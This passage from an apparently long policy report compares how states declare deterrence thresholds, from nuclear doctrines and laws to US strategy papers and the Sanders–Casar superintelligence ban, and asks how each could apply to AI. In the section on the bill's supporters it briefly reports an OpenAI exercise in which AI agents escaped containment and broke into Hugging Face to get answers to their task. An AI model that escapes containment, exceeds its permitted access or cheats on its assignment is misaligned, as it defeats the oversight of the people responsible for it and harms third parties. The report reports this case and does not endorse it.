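None of this specifies a threshold. In his remark about winning, Trump treated AI as a race but did not say where the race ends or what he would do if China came close to winning. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that Washington would resist losing, but would have to guess which Chinese project would provoke a response, so the remark fails the second condition of the four-part test.

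At the United Nations later that month, Trump vowed American leadership in "super intelligence" and rejected control of it by "globalists", according to Clark (2026) in *Trump*, an article for the conservative site RedState. The vow is an ambition, and the rejection identifies only which rules the United States will not accept. Neither statement sets a point at which a rival must stop, whereas Netanyahu had set one on the same occasion fourteen years earlier.

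Any line he drew there would also have been ambiguous, because his new name for AI was unclear. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had to explain the name to readers of a defense publication that same week.

### Speed, attention and wording

The clearest advantage of a spoken threat is speed. Zolfaghari recorded his threat at the only time it could have worked, while Trump's threat against the power plants was still pending.

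A speech can also attract far more attention than a ministry document. Netanyahu's drawing made front pages around the world, and even Fitzpatrick, who thought the line badly chosen, credited him with reminding people of a concrete danger after years of saber-rattling. Such attention could matter more for AI, since most voters have never heard of an intelligence recursion.

But people may notice the performance without understanding the threat. Arms Control Wonk complained that journalists had reported the confusion over the drawing, and its comic style, without trying to work out what it meant. Publicity can also make compliance harder. Herzog thought Iran might refuse to respect a public line because obeying it would be humiliating, and he would have preferred a quiet understanding with Washington on several lines.

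A speech can even reduce the pressure it is meant to apply. Allison noted that Netanyahu ended speculation about an Israeli attack before the American election in November by saying that Iran could not reach the line before the spring. A leader who announced that a rival was two years from automating AI research would give that rival two years of relative safety.

The greatest weakness of spoken threats is their wording, and improvisation makes it worse. In *I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line*, a former diplomatic correspondent for *The Washington Post* recalls a rule of thumb that prepared statements deserve more weight than answers at news conferences, because officials have usually argued over them first. Even so, the world took Obama's news conference answer about a red line more seriously than his staff had intended.

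Preparation alone does not prevent vagueness, since Netanyahu had a text and a diagram and still left out the number. His line was less vague than Obama's because IAEA reports let outsiders convert "the second stage" into kilograms and check Iran's progress every few months. No inspectorate publishes such figures for AI. If a president declared that no country may let AI build its own successors, rivals would ask whether a laboratory where AI writes most of the code, under human supervision, had already crossed the line. A speech could avoid this by referring to a definition written elsewhere, as Vladimir Putin did in 2024 when he announced changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine that a published document then set out.

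## Doctrine documents that state a threshold

On September 25, 2024, Vladimir Putin described changes to Russia's nuclear threshold in a speech at a Security Council conference on nuclear deterrence. He signed the new doctrine on November 19. The conference had not met for more than a year, and Russia normally holds it out of public view, according to TASS, the state news agency. This time Putin spoke publicly before the meeting continued behind closed doors, as TASS reported in *Defense minister takes the floor at Security Council's nuclear meeting*.

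Putin said specialists in several ministries had spent a year developing the changes (Liang and Mutalov, 2024, *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*). His speech therefore came near the end of the drafting, unlike Obama's remark on Syria, which his staff had to turn into policy afterward.

### Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024

The new text is available in English as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The table compares it with the 2020 version, drawing on *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) and *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024).

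| Situation | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with conventional weapons | Must threaten "the very existence of the state" | Must create "a critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| Countries that this condition protects | Russia | Russia and Belarus |
| Warning of an incoming attack | Launch of ballistic missiles | Also a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border |
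| Attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | On the territory of Russia or its allies | Also on Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | No specific provision | Counts as a joint attack by both |

The first change matters most. Ukrainian troops had seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, which violated Russia's territorial integrity but did not come close to threatening its existence. Grajewski points out that such an incursion could now be a condition for nuclear use. The document was also broader on this point than Putin's September speech, which had referred to a critical threat to "our sovereignty". The drafters added territorial integrity, which an enemy can violate by taking a few villages.

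Russia's doctrine does not define what makes a threat "critical" or how many drones make a launch "massive". Grajewski notes that it does not specify whether the conditions apply to the four Ukrainian provinces that Russia claimed to annex in 2022. It also does not specify what Russia would do to a nuclear power that had supported a joint attack. Some of the vagueness is official policy, since the doctrine's principles include keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response.

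The wording also leaves Putin free to do nothing. Russia wants its adversaries to recognize "the inevitability of retaliation", but it only "reserves the right" to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The doctrine binds government bodies, but the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Grajewski doubts that Putin would consult its clauses before deciding, and thinks the doctrine is mainly useful for manipulating how adversaries see the risk.

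The Russian text fairly clearly passes the four-part test when the test is applied to nuclear weapons instead of AI. The president signed it, it names the attacks that concern Russia, most of those attacks would be visible, and it includes a response. It is therefore a declaration in the strict sense, even though its threshold is imprecise.

### How other states responded

Western officials condemned the September speech but tried not to seem alarmed. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the changes "totally irresponsible". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called them "reckless and irresponsible" but thought his allies should not be drawn into discussing Russia's arsenal. Two days after the speech, thirteen Global South countries issued a communiqué, which China supported, urging states not to use or threaten to use weapons of mass destruction. Liang and Mutalov report all three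 reactions.

In November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the doctrine a "certain signal" to the West, according to the Kyiv Independent's *White House sees no indication of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons*. The White House replied that it had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and so had no reason to adjust its own, according to Cyprus Mail's *US won't change nuclear posture after Russia lowers threshold, White House says* (2024). American officials were judging the threat by what Russian forces did, which a doctrine alone cannot change.

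The first test came on November 19, the day Putin signed the doctrine. News had broken days earlier that Biden had decided to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deeper into Russia, and Ukraine did so that day. A non-nuclear state had struck Russia with a nuclear state's weapons, which was the situation the joint-attack provision described. Two days later Russia fired an experimental missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro but did not use nuclear weapons.

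The September speech may have prolonged Washington's hesitation, but it did not stop Biden. Nor did the doctrine make Ukraine leave Kursk. Defenders of the doctrine could reply that none of this was a critical threat, and that the doctrine was meant to deter something worse. They may be right, but nobody outside the Kremlin can check, because Russia never explained what "critical" meant. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) wrote that Russia had lowered its declared threshold, but it did not think the danger of nuclear use in Ukraine had risen.

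A government that declared an AI threshold after its rival had begun to automate AI research would similarly have to act at once or explain why the rival's existing work did not count.

### A place for AI in Russia's doctrine

Russia's nuclear doctrine does not mention AI, but Russia could add it without changing the doctrine's structure. Besides the conditions for nuclear use, the doctrine lists military risks that nuclear deterrence is supposed to neutralize, including a potential adversary's "development and deployment" of missile defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Most of the listed risks involve forces and weapons near Russia or aimed at it, but this one also covers what a rival develops on its own soil.

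Missile defense worries Russia because it could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, and a rival's superintelligence could do the same. The list of threats in Russia's doctrine already includes hypersonic weapons and unmanned combat vehicles, so Russia could add "AI systems capable of disabling strategic nuclear forces" without the phrase standing out.

However, such an addition would meet only the broad test, and only if outsiders could recognize the AI system in question. The list covers risks that could grow into threats, and Russia does not attach a response to any particular one. To threaten a response to AI, Russia would have to move it to the section on conditions for nuclear use, which would mean warning of nuclear war over a research program.

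Russia's nuclear doctrine could already cover some uses of AI. It allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if an adversary's actions affect infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An AI system that broke into Russia's nuclear command network could meet this condition, as could human hackers, because the condition depends on the effect of an action rather than the technology used.

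### The American cyberspace strategy of 2011

The Obama administration took a similar approach when it extended deterrence to cyberattacks in its International Strategy for Cyberspace, published on May 16, 2011. Obama described the strategy as the first American approach to unify work with other countries on "the full range of cyber issues", according to *International Law and the Future of Cyberspace*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law. Deterrence was only one part of the document, which also covered commerce, free expression and international cooperation.

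The central sentence on deterrence, quoted in Dark Reading's *White House Sets Global Cybersecurity Strategy*, committed the United States, "when warranted", to "respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as we would to any other threat". The administration also reserved the right to use all necessary diplomatic, informational, military and economic means, according to the Pentagon's account in *White House Launches U.S. International Cyber Strategy*.

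By comparing cyberattacks with other threats, the United States avoided writing new rules for them. It already had a right of self-defense, treaties with its allies and decades of practice in deciding how to answer an attack. But it did not specify how many computers an attacker could damage, or whether stealing files was as serious as destroying them, so a rival learned very little about where to stop.

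In late 2014 the United States accused North Korea of hacking Sony Pictures, a film studio, and destroying its data. Obama imposed sanctions in January 2015. Nobody could have predicted that response from the 2011 sentence, which was also compatible with a cyberattack or no response at all, so Obama could choose any of the three without breaking a promise.

The 2011 strategy carries strong authority as a declaration and includes a response, but it barely specifies a threshold. "Hostile acts" could cover anything from defacing a website to shutting down a power grid. The effects of a serious attack would be visible, although identifying the attacker might take weeks.

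A government could copy the sentence for AI by promising to respond to hostile uses of AI as it would to any other threat. Ministries would find this easy to approve because an attack carried out with AI is still an attack. The comparison does not work for AI development, because training a model in one's own data center does not obviously resemble any threat that armies and lawyers already know, unless a government argues that it is like building a nuclear weapon. A government that wanted to stop a rival's research would therefore have to write a new threshold.

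### What current American papers state about a rival's AI

The Trump administration has published several papers in which it could have stated an AI deterrence threshold, but they mostly describe what the United States wants from its own AI.

**The National Security Strategy of 2025** states that the administration wants American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to lead the world. China could learn from this goal for American industry that Washington intends to win, but not which Chinese project would bring a response.

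**The National Defense Strategy of January 2026** treats AI mainly as something American forces and their suppliers should adopt. Its clearest line for China is geographic. The Pentagon promises a strong defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and beyond.

Trump signed **National Security Presidential Memorandum 11** on June 5, 2026, to govern how the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt and use AI. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) called it the government's most comprehensive statement on using AI in war and intelligence. It replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum that the White House thought had slowed adoption. The passage that comes closest to addressing a rival's AI requires officials to work with willing companies to stop adversaries from stealing or replicating American models, according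 to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The stated concern was that Chinese laboratories had sent American models millions of queries and used the answers to copy their abilities. Trump did not threaten the laboratories with a response.

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) comes closest to the language of deterrence. It warns that potential adversaries are looking for ways to pursue their aims "below our threshold for military response", but does not state where that threshold is.

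They list AI and autonomy, alongside undersea warfare and space, as priorities for American battlefield dominance. They call for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space but only "competitive advantage" in AI, which they describe as a rapidly evolving area. They say adversaries are investing heavily in advanced technology, stealing intellectual property and controlling critical minerals, but do not single out AI in that list. They also acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security, and when. A government that is unsure what a technology will do, or how soon, would find it hard to say at what point it would fight over it.

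Chinese commentators still saw the strategy as hostile. *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026) ("The White House drops the pretense: a 'battle map' is exposed"), in the Chinese magazine *Globe* (环球杂志), emphasized the strategy's plan to turn the abilities of large AI models into military advantage. A rival can therefore be alarmed by a strategy without learning from it which actions to avoid.

The White House may soon have another occasion to address AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the White House science office, which led work on the technology strategy, still had to produce a separate AI plan.

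### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence" and to make sure the technology benefits Americans, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

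The 120 days for the Force's report end on February 1, 2027, if they are counted from the announcement. The Associated Press mentioned no deadline, so the date could be later if the count began with a separate order.

The membership would suit a report that discussed a threshold. Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to detect a crossing, Michael knows what the armed forces could do about it, and Bessent has handled the AI talks with China. But Trump's announcement suggests a different kind of report. He told the Force to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, and he did not mention deterring China. He had met the heads of AI companies the week before and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A report on those subjects could leave out what Washington would do about a foreign project.

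### Chinese white papers

China's government also publishes white papers on security, which contain more about restraint than threats when they discuss AI. Its May 2025 paper on national security presents AI largely as a technology for China to both develop and regulate. The November 2025 paper on arms control sets a condition for military use by calling for human control of weapons. Neither paper commits China to act against another country that builds more advanced AI.

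The Chinese text that comes closest to a complaint about a rival's AI is a December 2021 position paper on military AI, in which China asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. This resembles the fear behind MAIM, but China did not say how much advantage would count as absolute or how it would respond. It could specify both in a future white paper, but it would then have to consider whether its own laboratories might cross that threshold first.

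### How clearance makes wording general

An official draft usually passes through several agencies, and each can object to wording that would cause that agency trouble. Suppose a White House aide begins with an exact threat: "If a foreign state allows AI systems to design their successors without human approval, we will disable the data centers that do it." The objections below are invented but reasonable.

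1. Intelligence officials cannot tell from abroad whether a human approved a design, and they do not want to reveal which signs they can detect. They replace the activity with "destabilizing AI development".
2. Government lawyers point out that the right of self-defense normally depends on an armed attack, which research is not. They add "consistent with international law".
3. Military planners do not want to promise strikes on targets they may be unable to reach. They change "disable the data centers" to "take appropriate measures".
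4. Economic officials worry that American companies, whose models already do much of their AI research, would meet the original description. They limit the sentence to "potential adversaries".

The published sentence would then read: "The United States will take appropriate measures, consistent with international law, in response to destabilizing AI development by potential adversaries." A rival could no longer tell what would trigger the threat, even though nobody had tried to undermine it. The first change does the most damage because it makes the threshold vague, while the others mainly affect the response and the target.

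Agencies sometimes approve blunt threats, such as the warning to North Korea in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, probably because any agency would easily recognize a nuclear attack. Vague wording can also be deliberate, as some of Russia's is. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether vague wording is a strategy or a compromise between agencies, and a rival that assumes it is a compromise will take it less seriously.

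### What a classified annex can hold

Officials can put details they do not want to publish in a classified annex. For an AI threshold, these could include the amount of computing power that would cause alarm, the foreign laboratories to watch, the evidence needed before acting, the available forms of sabotage and who may authorize them. Officials could also admit there that American intelligence cannot see some of these things, since admitting it publicly would ruin the threat.

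The United States has already covered a closely related subject in such an annex. White House (2024), the Biden memorandum that Trump later replaced, had a classified annex that covered "countering adversary use of AI" that posed a risk to the country. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported, making it due by September 3. Either annex might contain a threshold, but there is no public evidence that either does.

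Before 2020, Russia kept its documents on nuclear use confidential, including versions from 1999 and 2010. According to a Security Council source cited by Grajewski, the 2010 version made a threat to sovereignty and territorial integrity the main condition for nuclear use. If the source was right, Russia had written part of what looked new in 2024 into a secret document fourteen years earlier.

Washington could also pass the relevant lines of an annex to Beijing privately, which would let it warn China without facing a domestic audience. This would not be a public declaration, but an annex could speed one up, because its drafters would already have settled the arguments over definitions and responses that make a public document slow to write.

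## Laws that state a threshold

China and North Korea have each written a threat of force into a published law. China did so in 2005 to stop Taiwan from becoming formally independent, and North Korea did so in 2022 to protect its leadership and its nuclear arsenal. The US Congress has passed laws on AI in the armed forces, and two of its members introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Neither the laws nor the bill contains a threat against a foreign government over its AI.

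### China's Anti-Secession Law

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on March 14, 2005, by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions. Under Article 8, which JURIST's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) quotes, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" in any of three situations:

1. "Taiwan independence" forces bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, "under any name or by any means".
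2. Major incidents occur that would entail Taiwan's secession.
3. The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

The phrase "under any name" prevents Taiwan from escaping the threat by calling independence something else, such as constitutional reform. An AI law would need similar wording, because a laboratory could easily describe automated research as a productivity tool. The other two conditions are much looser. The law does not define a major incident, and Beijing alone would judge whether the possibilities for reunification were exhausted, so that condition could be met without Taiwan doing anything new.

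The State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decide on the measures, carry them out and then report to the legislature's Standing Committee. The officials who would have to act therefore also decide whether anything has happened that requires action, even though the word "shall" makes the response sound compulsory. "Non-peaceful means" could be anything from a blockade to an invasion. If the state uses force, the law requires it to do its utmost to protect civilians and foreigners in Taiwan, according to the text in China Daily.

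China had already made most of this threat in a government white paper in 2000, which threatened force if Taiwan separated from China under any name, if a foreign country occupied it, or if its government refused indefinitely to negotiate. CSIS's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) describes the law as reiterating Beijing's existing policy and "red lines".

Beijing probably turned to the legislature because Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, had won reelection in 2004 and planned a new constitution, which Chinese leaders saw as a route to independence. The nearly unanimous vote showed that China's leadership was united behind the threat. The law also gave Beijing a counterpart to the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that American officials cite when they sell weapons to Taiwan. In that act, Congress declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be "of grave concern to the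 United States", but left the president and Congress to decide how to respond if that happened.

Taiwan has not declared independence since the law passed in 2005. That is weak evidence that the law deterred it, because Washington also opposed Chen's plans and most people in Taiwan preferred to leave its status alone. The harm to China is easier to identify, since hundreds of thousands of people protested in Taipei and European governments put off a plan to lift their arms embargo on China.

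If we apply the four-part test to secession instead of AI, a formal declaration of independence would meet all four conditions, so the law declares a threshold in the strict sense. The clause on exhausted possibilities would fail the test on its own, because an outsider cannot observe when Beijing decides that they are exhausted.

### North Korea's law on nuclear forces

North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly adopted its law on September 8, 2022. It replaced a 2013 law that provided for nuclear weapons to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear power. The new law allows North Korea to use them in five situations:

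1. An enemy has launched an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or North Korea judges that one is imminent.
2. An enemy has attacked the country's leadership or nuclear command, or is about to, even with conventional weapons.
3. An enemy has launched a deadly attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
4. North Korea has to use nuclear weapons to keep a war from spreading or dragging on, or to take the initiative in it.
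5. Some other catastrophe threatens the state's existence or its people's safety, and only nuclear weapons can answer it.

The conditions on imminent attacks in North Korea's law permit preemption, which MAIM also relies on. A rival can at least use them to tell which actions to avoid. The condition on taking the initiative could cover almost any point in a war that North Korea was losing. The law leaves the decision to Kim Jong Un, who has sole command of the nuclear forces.

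North Korea's law removes discretion in one case. If an attack endangers the system that commands the nuclear forces, those forces must strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan drawn up in advance. This is about as close as a statute can come to Schelling's driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The clause was probably a reply to South Korea, whose military plans include killing the North's leaders in a war. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the weapons or officers would follow standing orders. A launch by machine would violate the UN General Assembly's 2025 demand for human control, which North Korea voted against.

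An automatic response would be a poor choice for an AI threshold. North Korea's officers would usually know whether missiles had hit their command posts, but a government might be badly mistaken about a distant laboratory, and an automatic response would leave nobody able to reconsider.

The assembly's deputies approve whatever Kim proposes, so he used the legislature mainly to tell Washington and Seoul that disarmament talks were pointless. He told the deputies that the law made North Korea's nuclear status irreversible and left nothing to bargain over. The law does little to bind Kim himself, since he replaced the 2013 version when it no longer suited him.

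### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026, the week of Xi's state visit. The bill contains three limits on AI. The table combines the definitions reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) with the bill's wording on precursors, as quoted in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026).

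| Limit | What it covers | How an outsider could detect a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | A system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | By testing the system, if its owner allows it |
| Ban on "precursor" traits | A system with even one of six listed characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence | By testing the system or watching how its developer uses it |
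| Temporary pause on advanced AI | A system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | By counting chips and the time they run |

The first precursor trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list also includes the ability of a system to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for internal use.

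The definition of superintelligence changed during September. The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. News reports on the introduced bill describe only systems that exceed human performance. The difference is large, because the earlier wording would also have banned AGI as Stokes defines it.

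The computing limit is by far the most exact, but it is also low. An Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 3,000 of them would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 96 days. They would need only a few megawatts of power and could fit in an ordinary-looking building. American inspectors with legal powers could enforce that limit at home, but satellites could easily miss a violation abroad.

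The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued safety rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the law's sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

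The bill is much milder toward foreign projects. The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also lists coordination with allies, and policies "such as export controls", to prevent anyone from developing it. The sponsors name no penalty for a government that develops it anyway.

Even as a restraint pledge, the bill could leave Beijing with doubts. According to the bill's summary, the ban applies to any "person or entity", and American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. A Chinese official would want explicit language covering the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, whose projects China would fear most.

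### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research and development. In a *Machine Gods* podcast interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at RSI, according to Reason. He wanted the next Congress to prioritize the bill and thought some Republicans might vote for it.

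Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, had announced a similar plan in September. His bill would include a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would put into American law almost the same line, the intelligence recursion, that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed for deterring rivals. But when the podcast asked Casar how his ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions the term once and never defines it. Reason notes that the nearest definition is the trait about automating or greatly accelerating research. This covers much more than a recursion, since a model that saves human researchers half their time might qualify even if they still made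 every important decision.

A narrow bill would therefore have to define how much human involvement separates ordinary use from a recursion, which the debate over MAIM left open. If Congress passed such a definition, the president could cite it in a warning to China. The existing bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

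### Supporters and critics of the Sanders–Casar bill

The sponsors argue that the companies have admitted they are losing control of their technology. Their main example is an OpenAI safety exercise in which more than a thousand AI agents escaped containment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The sponsors add that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They also cite past promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay work that became too dangerous, and present the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word.

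Some employees of these companies agree. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

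Critics object to the bill's breadth and its effect on competition with China. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would punish people for what a system might lead to rather than for harm it had done, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The magazine's most damaging evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading laboratories would break the law on the day it took effect.

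The sponsors might accept that result, since they want to stop those laboratories. But it would make the precursor list almost useless as a deterrence threshold. A rival whose models already had one of the traits would have to give up systems it was already using to avoid a response, rather than just stop developing them further.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) criticized the proposal before its full text appeared. He supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind. He also warns that authoritarian governments could exploit the rules because AI abilities are hard to measure. He prefers a rule that lets developers build more capable systems once they can show an independent authority that they have them under control.

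Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, also wanted a "more measured approach". He had earlier called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

Casar replied to people who want an international agreement first that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not address Marcus's worry about what China would do during an American ban. Supporters could better answer him by arguing that if superintelligence is as likely to escape its makers' control as they believe, building it first would not make the United States safe, and the ban would be worthwhile even if it only delayed the technology. This argument's strength depends on how much a pause in the country with the leading laboratories would slow everyone else.

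The bill faces long odds in the current Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reports.

### What Congress has already enacted

Congress has been more willing to address AI in the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy. In the act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress declared that American use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that it takes "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement a month earlier had concerned the decision itself, while Congress also addressed carrying it out.

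The provision is a fairly soft restraint pledge. It is a statement of policy that uses "should" and carries no penalty.

The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, deals more directly with rivals. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. A Senate bill from July 2025 had proposed a similar body called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. According to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50, that committee would have included the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and would have examined adversaries' AGI capabilities and the threats they could pose.

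The enacted version still requires the committee to assess how adversaries are pursuing advanced AI, including AGI, and how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems itself. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It has no authority to declare a threshold, but if it assessed which Chinese projects would alarm the Pentagon, and how soon, Congress would have much of what it needs to write one.

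### Turning a domestic ban into a threat

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish only people whom American prosecutors can reach, so it would not threaten China. If a laboratory in Hangzhou automated its research, the law would not require Washington to respond, and it would keep American laboratories from matching it. Export controls that apply regardless of what China does might slow a Chinese project, but they would give China no reason to stop at the threshold, because stopping would not get the controls lifted.

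An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in March, came slightly closer to making the response conditional (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without protective laws of their own. China could avoid those restrictions by passing such laws, rather than by stopping at a particular point in AI development.

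Congress could turn a domestic ban into a threat by adding a clause of a kind it has used before.

**Sanctions.** The Glenn Amendment of 1994 required the president to sanction any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. India and then Pakistan tested in May 1998, and Bill Clinton sanctioned both. The law made sanctions almost certain, but both governments evidently thought a bomb was worth the economic harm. Congress began to loosen the sanctions within months, partly because they hurt American farmers. A state that expected superintelligence to bring it world dominance would probably accept sanctions even more readily.

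**Required findings.** The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred most American aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this even as the evidence against it grew, because Pakistan was helping them arm the resistance to Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. An AI version could require the president to certify each year that no Chinese laboratory had fully automated its research. The president could not then stay silent, but would be under pressure to certify whatever was convenient. If the intelligence was too poor to support a certificate, China might be penalized for something it had not done.

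In January 1955, Congress took five days to authorize President Eisenhower to use American forces to defend Taiwan, then usually called Formosa in English. The Formosa Resolution let him act without requiring it, and it left unclear whether he would defend two small islands close to the Chinese coast. A similar resolution on AI would let a president threaten a rival's data centers with Congress's backing, though many members would hesitate to approve attacks on a nuclear power over AI research.

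This hypothetical clause would meet all four parts of the test: "If the President determines that a foreign state has allowed AI systems to design their successors without human approval, the President shall bar that state from American cloud computing services within 30 days." It names the activity and the response, and a spy or an inspector could in principle discover that a state had crossed the threshold. The president would still control the finding, as Reagan did with Pakistan. Congress votes for sanctions far more often than it authorizes force, so a law that declared an AI threshold would most likely take this form.

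A domestic ban would make such a clause easier to defend. China could not complain that Washington was forbidding others to do what American companies did, and economic officials would have no reason to weaken the description to protect those companies. But the combination could be harder to pass than either part alone. Members of Congress who oppose regulating AI companies would dislike the ban, and some progressives who support the ban would be wary of a confrontation with China.

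## Restraint pledges that led to shared prohibitions

A government can promise to limit its own conduct without waiting for a rival's consent, and then ask other states to make the same promise. The United States did this with biological weapons in 1969 and with one type of anti-satellite test in 2022. Most states later joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. About three dozen states have made the same promise about anti-satellite tests, but Russia and China have refused.

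### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and the debris endangered the crew of the International Space Station, two of whom were Russian. The next month, Vice President Kamala Harris asked National Security Council staff to work with the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies on new norms for space, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022).

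On April 18, 2022, at a Space Force base in California, Vice President Harris announced that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing" (Harris, 2022, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms*). She said no other nation had made such a commitment and called on all of them to join.

The wording is very narrow:

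- "Destructive" leaves the United States free to fire a missile at an empty point in space. Russia had tested its Nudol missile that way several times before 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*.
- "Direct-ascent" covers missiles that fly straight up to their target. It leaves out weapons already in orbit, lasers and jammers.
- "Testing" leaves out use in a war, and the United States can keep its missiles.

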